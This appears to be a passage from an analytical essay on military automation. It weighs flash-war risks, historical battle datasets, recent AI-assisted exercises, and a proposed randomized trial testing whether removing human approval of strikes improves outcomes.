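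Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a program that reinforced Soviet fears. The Soviet Union used it in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks of donated blood. The KGB rewarded officers for sending in reports, so they sent worthless ones.

### Would faster war be less stable?

Scharre compares the danger to high-frequency trading, where firms had to automate to keep up with one another. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs reacted to each other. One exchange's safeguard stopped trading in a key contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. He fears a "flash war" in which automated forces escalate in the same way, with no exchange to stop them. He likes the idea of a speed limit on war but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it. He expects a flash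 war to be decades away and disputes that there is an AI spending race, since AI is roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, made the fullest version of this argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. They argued that two rival swarms of autonomous weapons in a crisis would interact in ways neither side could test beforehand, because neither would share its software with the other. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and open fire. Each side would also fear losing its swarm to a first strike and so feel pressure to attack early. Altmann and Sauer wanted governments to agree to keep weapons under human control before such swarms spread. Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong, and prefers narrower rules and an equivalent of the exchange's circuit breakers.

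Horowitz agreed in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019 that speed could make a crisis more dangerous, since a government that expects to lose within hours has a reason to strike first. But he thought commanders would be reluctant to use weapons they might lose control of, and that this would slow the spread of the most dangerous kinds. The Army's treatment of Patriot and the Air Force's order suggest that this reluctance is weak before an accident and stronger after one.

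Machines may also make some crises easier to end. When Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If a pilot had died, calling off the strike might have been much harder. Scharre adds that better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder, as it did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the United States could show its allies that an invasion was coming.

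Both examples depended on somebody having time to think, and so did the best-known nuclear false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain, but he judged it a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five. The case for automating nuclear decisions is that incoming missiles may leave leaders only minutes to respond. Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that governments which doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike are the most likely to automate these decisions. Those governments would be acting out of fear, with even less chance to test the system than Parnas had.

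## What evidence would show whether decision speed decides outcomes?

A general staff that drops human approval because it fears a faster rival is relying on a theory that nobody has properly tested. Testing is hard partly because the machine-speed premise combines four claims, and people often use evidence for one as if it supported another. The claim about single engagements is nearly enough to justify automating a ship's close-in gun, but all four are needed to justify letting software run a strike campaign.

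| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Data that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster deciding wins engagements | The quicker of two matched sides wins clearly more often | It wins no more often, or wins only by hitting many wrong targets | Air combat trials, staff exercises, histories of several hundred battles |
| Engagement wins add up to campaign wins | The side that wins early engagements keeps winning and takes its objectives | It runs out of shells, fuel or troops, or the enemy adapts | Campaign histories, loss counts |
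| Campaign wins secure war aims | Beaten governments concede what the winner went to war for | They fight on, or the winner settles for less | Lists of wars and their results since the early 1800s |
| Human approval is the step that limits pace | Targets often escape while awaiting approval | Searching, planning or transport takes most of the time | Time-stamped logs, mostly secret, and a few published timings |

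An analyst who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming that the ones above it hold, should give the whole chain only about 41%.

RAND's Link 16 figures are the best evidence for the claim about engagements, but the linked pilots also saw more than their opponents, so the figures can't separate the effect of quicker decisions from the effect of better information. A cleaner test would compare two sides that see the same things and differ only in how long they take to decide.

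Small advantages can add up over a campaign, which sceptics sometimes underrate. If a campaign consists of 21 engagements and goes to whoever wins more of them, a side that wins 55% of its engagements would win 68% of its campaigns, and one that wins 65% would win 92%. But this assumes that earlier engagements don't affect later ones. If the faster side has used up its shells by the tenth engagement, or the enemy has learned its habits by the fifth, much of the advantage disappears. Researchers should therefore check whether the faster side wins as often late in a campaign as it did at the start.

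The claim about war aims is harder to test. Governments won most of their wars against insurgents in the nineteenth century. After the First World War their armies moved much faster, but governments increasingly lost or made concessions. This is only suggestive, because so many other things had changed. The war on Iran has so far counted against the claim, but it is one war and it isn't over.

The claim about approval is the easiest to check because it mainly requires measuring time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied two slower military processes, resupplying guns with ammunition and planning each day's air sorties. Planning the sorties traditionally takes 72 hours, and the centre's analysts think software could let planners revisit that timeline while preserving human judgement. If commanders spent two of those hours on approvals (an invented figure), removing the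 approvals would shorten the cycle by less than 3%.

In an account published by the Modern War Institute, officers who used AI during a brigade's training rotation say it helped most with tasks that involved a lot of clerical work and little judgement. The brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving its own orders from division, which was faster than usual. This is one unit's experience, but records like it could settle this claim if armies published more of them.

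### What studies of past battles measured

In principle, analysts could count how often the quicker side won past battles. The most widely used collection of battles comes from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), which worked for the US Army. The Dupuy Institute lists HERO's 1983 study, which covered 600 land battles between 1600 and 1973 and included judgements about what affected the results. A later version has 660 battles, with more than 140 numbers for each, including starting strengths, casualties, terrain, weather and the commanders' ability. Published descriptions mention no figure for how long a headquarters took to decide, and one would probably be impossible to find for a battle fought in 1650.

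Rotte and Schmidt (2003), in *On the production of victory*, analysed battles from the same period, 1600 to 1973. They used a method from economics that estimates how much a factory's output depends on its workers and machines without modelling everything that happens inside. They treated success in battle as the output, and troops, weapons, leadership and morale as inputs. They found that having more troops remained crucial throughout the period, contrary to recent writers who stressed technology. Leadership, morale and surprise also continued to matter as weapons improved.

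Surprise is the input closest to speed, but the surprises at Sedan and 73 Easting owed little to quick decisions on the day. A link between surprise and victory is therefore only weak evidence that quick decisions lead to victory. Scores for things like leadership may also be inflated for winners, because people rating a general who died three centuries ago usually know whether he won.

In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested whether Biddle's modern system of force employment helped to explain the results of a set of decisive battles, each counted as a victory or a defeat. Other scholars generally cite the study as support for Biddle. His theory has no term for decision speed, so support for it doesn't show that speed is unimportant, but it does suggest that any study of speed has to allow for force employment.

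Critics object that the two authors picked the decisive battles knowing how each war had ended, and that recording only a win or loss leaves out the winner's losses. China won the battle of Lang Son against Vietnam in 1979, but the Vietnamese inflicted such heavy losses that the Chinese decided not to go on to Hanoi. The same problem applies to whole wars. The United States suffered fewer than three casualties for every hundred Iraqi casualties in 1991, and the Soviet Union suffered more than five for every Finnish one in the Winter War of 1939–40, yet a standard dataset lists both just as winners.

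Grauer's later work on command structures is the research closest to decision speed. In *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power*, Grauer (2017) argues that an army responds faster and better if each officer commands few subordinates and junior officers can decide for themselves. His main example is the battle of Liaoyang in 1904, which Japan won against a larger Russian force in prepared positions. Each Japanese officer had three or fewer direct subordinates. The Russian commander, General Kuropatkin, had eight, often bypassed them to give orders directly to the front, and once personally directed the movement of half an artillery battery. When Japanese officers found a weak spot and attacked it, the Russians there couldn't respond properly until Kuropatkin authorised it.

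This is fairly good evidence that waiting for approval can lose a battle. But the authority was a general's over his own officers, and the Japanese delegated it to people who could see the ground. Kuropatkin also ordered the final withdrawal because he misunderstood how strong his own forces were, and a faster decision based on the same mistake would have been no better. Grauer sees the same pattern in conflicts from the Mongol conquests to the 2003 Iraq War. He measures how command was structured, which researchers can often find in the archives, rather than how long commanders took to decide.

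Studies of whole wars bear even less directly on decision speed. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability as explanations of victory in wars between states, and found relative military capability the most consistent predictor. Its results on democracy show how much one country can matter in a small sample, because whether democracies everywhere seem to win more often depends on whether the researchers classify Israel as Western.

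### Why the records can't settle it

Even if the datasets included decision times, the effect of speed would be hard to isolate, because competent armies tend to be both faster and better. Suppose half of all armies are well trained and win 70% of their battles, while the other half are badly trained and win 30%. Suppose speed makes no difference, but 80% of the good armies decide quickly and only 20% of the bad ones do. The quick armies will then win 62% of their battles and the slow ones 38%. A researcher who compared only speed and results would find a 24-point gap that speed did not cause.

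Researchers usually deal with this by comparing armies of similar quality. That works poorly when the data cover few wars and the same armies appear repeatedly. Biddle noted that the twentieth-century battles in HERO's data come from 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and that 85% of the battles involve the United States, Germany or Israel. All three are known for letting junior commanders act on their own judgement, so the data contain rather few good armies that decided slowly.

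Better records probably exist for recent wars. Software like Maven could log when each target appeared, who approved it and when the weapon landed, but armed forces keep such logs secret. Companies that sell the software can see some of the evidence, but they have good reason to publish only the favourable parts. The United States and Israel have also used AI mostly against much weaker enemies, in Gaza and Iran. If a side would have won 95% of its engagements anyway, faster decisions can raise its win rate by at most five percentage points.

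Ukraine is a better test case because both sides are strong and Ukrainian units adopted the Delta software at different times. A researcher could compare brigades that already had it with similar brigades that were still waiting, over the same months. If the better brigades got it first, the comparison would overstate the software's effect, so the researcher would need to check how the two groups had performed before either had it. The Ukrainian defence ministry would have to release the adoption dates and loss figures, and some of that information would be useful to Russia.

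### What recent exercises have tested

American forces have run many exercises with AI in 2025 and 2026, but no published exercise appears to have varied approval time at random and recorded who won.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in a staff-college exercise on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers used AI to test their plans for a campaign in the Pacific. They completed nine full turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed one or two. Each turn lets a staff rehearse part of a plan against what the enemy might do, so nine turns should expose more weaknesses than two. But the number of turns doesn't show whether the final plans were better. Finding that out would require fighting them against an opponent.

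Another article in Small Wars Journal describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a traditional staff with one that used AI for mission analysis. In this stage of planning, a staff works out what its orders require. The staff with AI worked more efficiently and produced good written products, though people still had to oversee the AI. The experiment had a comparison group, but it tested only the planning, not the battle.

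The claim closest to a controlled result is also the hardest to check. *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026) reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. It attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization", and it promotes an eBook by Scale AI, which sells such tools. It also says that, under the American military's Joint Warfighting Concept, the side that decides faster wins. If so, the US military has already accepted the conclusion that such tests should examine.

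The Air Force's planning trials have similar limits. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) cites recommendations that came 16 times faster, and according to Host, Colonel Ohlund told reporters that the May event pointed to a larger "volume of viable options". In July the Army took a planning tool called COA-GPT to its largest experiment. The tool's programme manager said it makes planners "faster, more efficient, and more effective" (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*), but the manager was describing their own product. At none of these events did anyone measure what would happen without an officer approving the strikes.

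Outside the military, *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) had people play a game with advice from two AI assistants, one for attack and one for defence. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and the researchers asked them afterwards whether that was enough. Randomly giving some players 30 seconds and others five minutes would make this kind of game a cheap pilot for a test of decision speed. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a tournament that pits American service members against AI, which should show who plays better but not how much a side loses by requiring human approval.

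### A trial that varies only the approval

A trial that simply compared strikes with and without approval would mix together the time that approval costs and the mistakes it catches. A better one would have three versions of the same headquarters:

- With **no approval**, the software orders each strike itself while an officer watches.
- With **approval**, an officer must authorise each strike.
- With **delay only**, the software waits as long as officers usually take, but nobody checks anything.

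Comparing outcomes in the no-approval and delay-only conditions measures any harm from the delay, while comparing the approval and delay-only conditions measures any benefit from the check itself.

Suppose 24 staffs of similar experience each fight 21 engagements in random order, seven in each of the three versions. Because every staff fights in every version, a brilliant staff helps all three equally. The random order stops the staffs' growing skill from favouring one version. The staffs should have the same guns, drones, software and limited supply of ammunition each time, because unlimited shells would make speed look more useful than it is.

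The opponent has to be a real team that wants to win. It should be free to use decoys, jam the drones, hide near civilians and do nothing for an hour, and nobody should tell it which version it faces. The organisers should write down what counts as a win before the first run and publish the results whatever they are. Joint Forces Command refloated its sunken fleet in a 2002 exercise partly because it was not bound to accept the result.

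Umpires would record whether the staff took its objectives by a set time, what each side lost, and how many strikes hit something the staff should have left alone. Counting those strikes requires an exercise area with ambulances, farms, schools and friendly troops whose identity the umpires know for certain. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues could score West Point cadets because they knew the right answer to each identification.

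The number of runs depends on how big an effect the organisers want to be able to see. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two win rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If faster decisions raise the win rate from 50% to 65%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 runs of each version. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more runs.

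| Win rate rises from 50% to | Runs needed in each version |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,562 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 65% | 167 |
| 75% | 55 |

Running each of the three versions 167 times requires 501 engagements, and 24 staffs fighting 21 each would supply 504. If an engagement takes a day and four sites operate at once, the experiment would take 126 working days, or about six months. That would be expensive but possible for a defence department that wants to reorganise itself based on the results.

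Ten runs of each version, closer to the size of most exercises, would be nearly useless. Even if the true win rate were one half in both versions, one would by chance produce at least three more wins than the other in about a quarter of such trials.

The proposed trial could still leave the main question open. Suppose the staffs win 65% of runs with no approval, 50% with delay only and 60% with approval. The delay then lowers the win rate by 15 points, but the officer's check raises it by ten, so removing approval gains only five points. Telling 65% from 60% reliably would take about 1,470 runs in each version. The trial could, however, rule out a large gain. If staffs with and without approval both won half their runs, the organisers could be fairly confident that removing approval would raise the win rate by no more than about 11 points.

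The trial would also have difficulty detecting a difference in wrongful strikes if they are rare. If a staff hits a protected site in 10% of runs with approval and 20% without, the trial needs about 197 runs of each version to detect the difference, only slightly more than planned. If the true figures are 1% and 2%, it needs more than 2,300 of each. A mistake as rare as the one at Minab would probably never occur in the trial, and preventing rare mistakes of that size is much of the purpose of approval.

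Testing the claim about campaigns would take even more resources. The organisers could link engagements in groups of seven, with losses and ammunition carried over, and randomly assign whole campaigns to the three versions. The 504 runs would make 72 campaigns, 24 in each version, which is enough to detect a rise in the win rate from 50% to about 85% but nothing much smaller. Nobody can randomly assign how governments fight real wars, so the claim that campaign wins secure war aims will always depend on historical evidence.

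### Can simulation supply the runs?

Large wargames can't supply 501 runs. In March 2026 the US Air Force held a two-week game in which more than 150 participants played six 24-hour moves (Jamison (2026), *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*). At that pace, 501 games in a row would take about 19 years. The Air Force also introduced WarMatrix, software that records key decisions and the evidence behind them, and such records would let researchers time each step. On 30 November an Air Force official predicted that AI would transform wargames (Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

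A computer playing both sides could finish thousands of runs overnight, but the results would depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. If they model an officer's approval as a four-minute delay and leave out his chance of spotting an ambulance, removing approval will always look good. If they assume that he catches every mistake, it may always look bad. They would also find it hard to model fear, exhaustion, broken radios, an officer who has stopped reading what he signs, and tricks the enemy hasn't thought of yet.

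Past battles are a weak check on a simulation. Lawrence (2019), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)*, republished a 1997 test of a model that predicts the winners of past engagements. Seven of its 23 runs of First World War fighting had some problem. Three of the seven were fixed when the analysts gave one side a higher effectiveness rating, which Lawrence admits it may not have deserved. An analyst who knows the winner can usually find a rating that makes the model predict that winner, but this isn't possible for a future war.

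The scoring needs checking too, because an AI judge that favoured bold moves would make the faster version look better in every run, and adding more runs wouldn't correct it. *Thumb on the scale*, an October 2026 paper by a consultant who designs wargames, applies the practices of human wargame umpires to AI judges. The players in its exercise followed fixed scripts, so it can help with scoring runs but offers little evidence of how a staff under pressure would behave.

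The most practical compromise is to have a computer simulate the shells, drones and weather while people staff the headquarters on both sides. This preserves the effects of tired officers and an inventive enemy, and makes it practical to repeat a run hundreds of times. The organisers could then repeat a few runs with real troops to see whether the results agree. Twenty live runs would be too few for this, because a true win rate of 65% could easily show up as anything from 44% to 86%. With 100 runs, the range would be 56% to 74%, which would at least distinguish it from an even chance.
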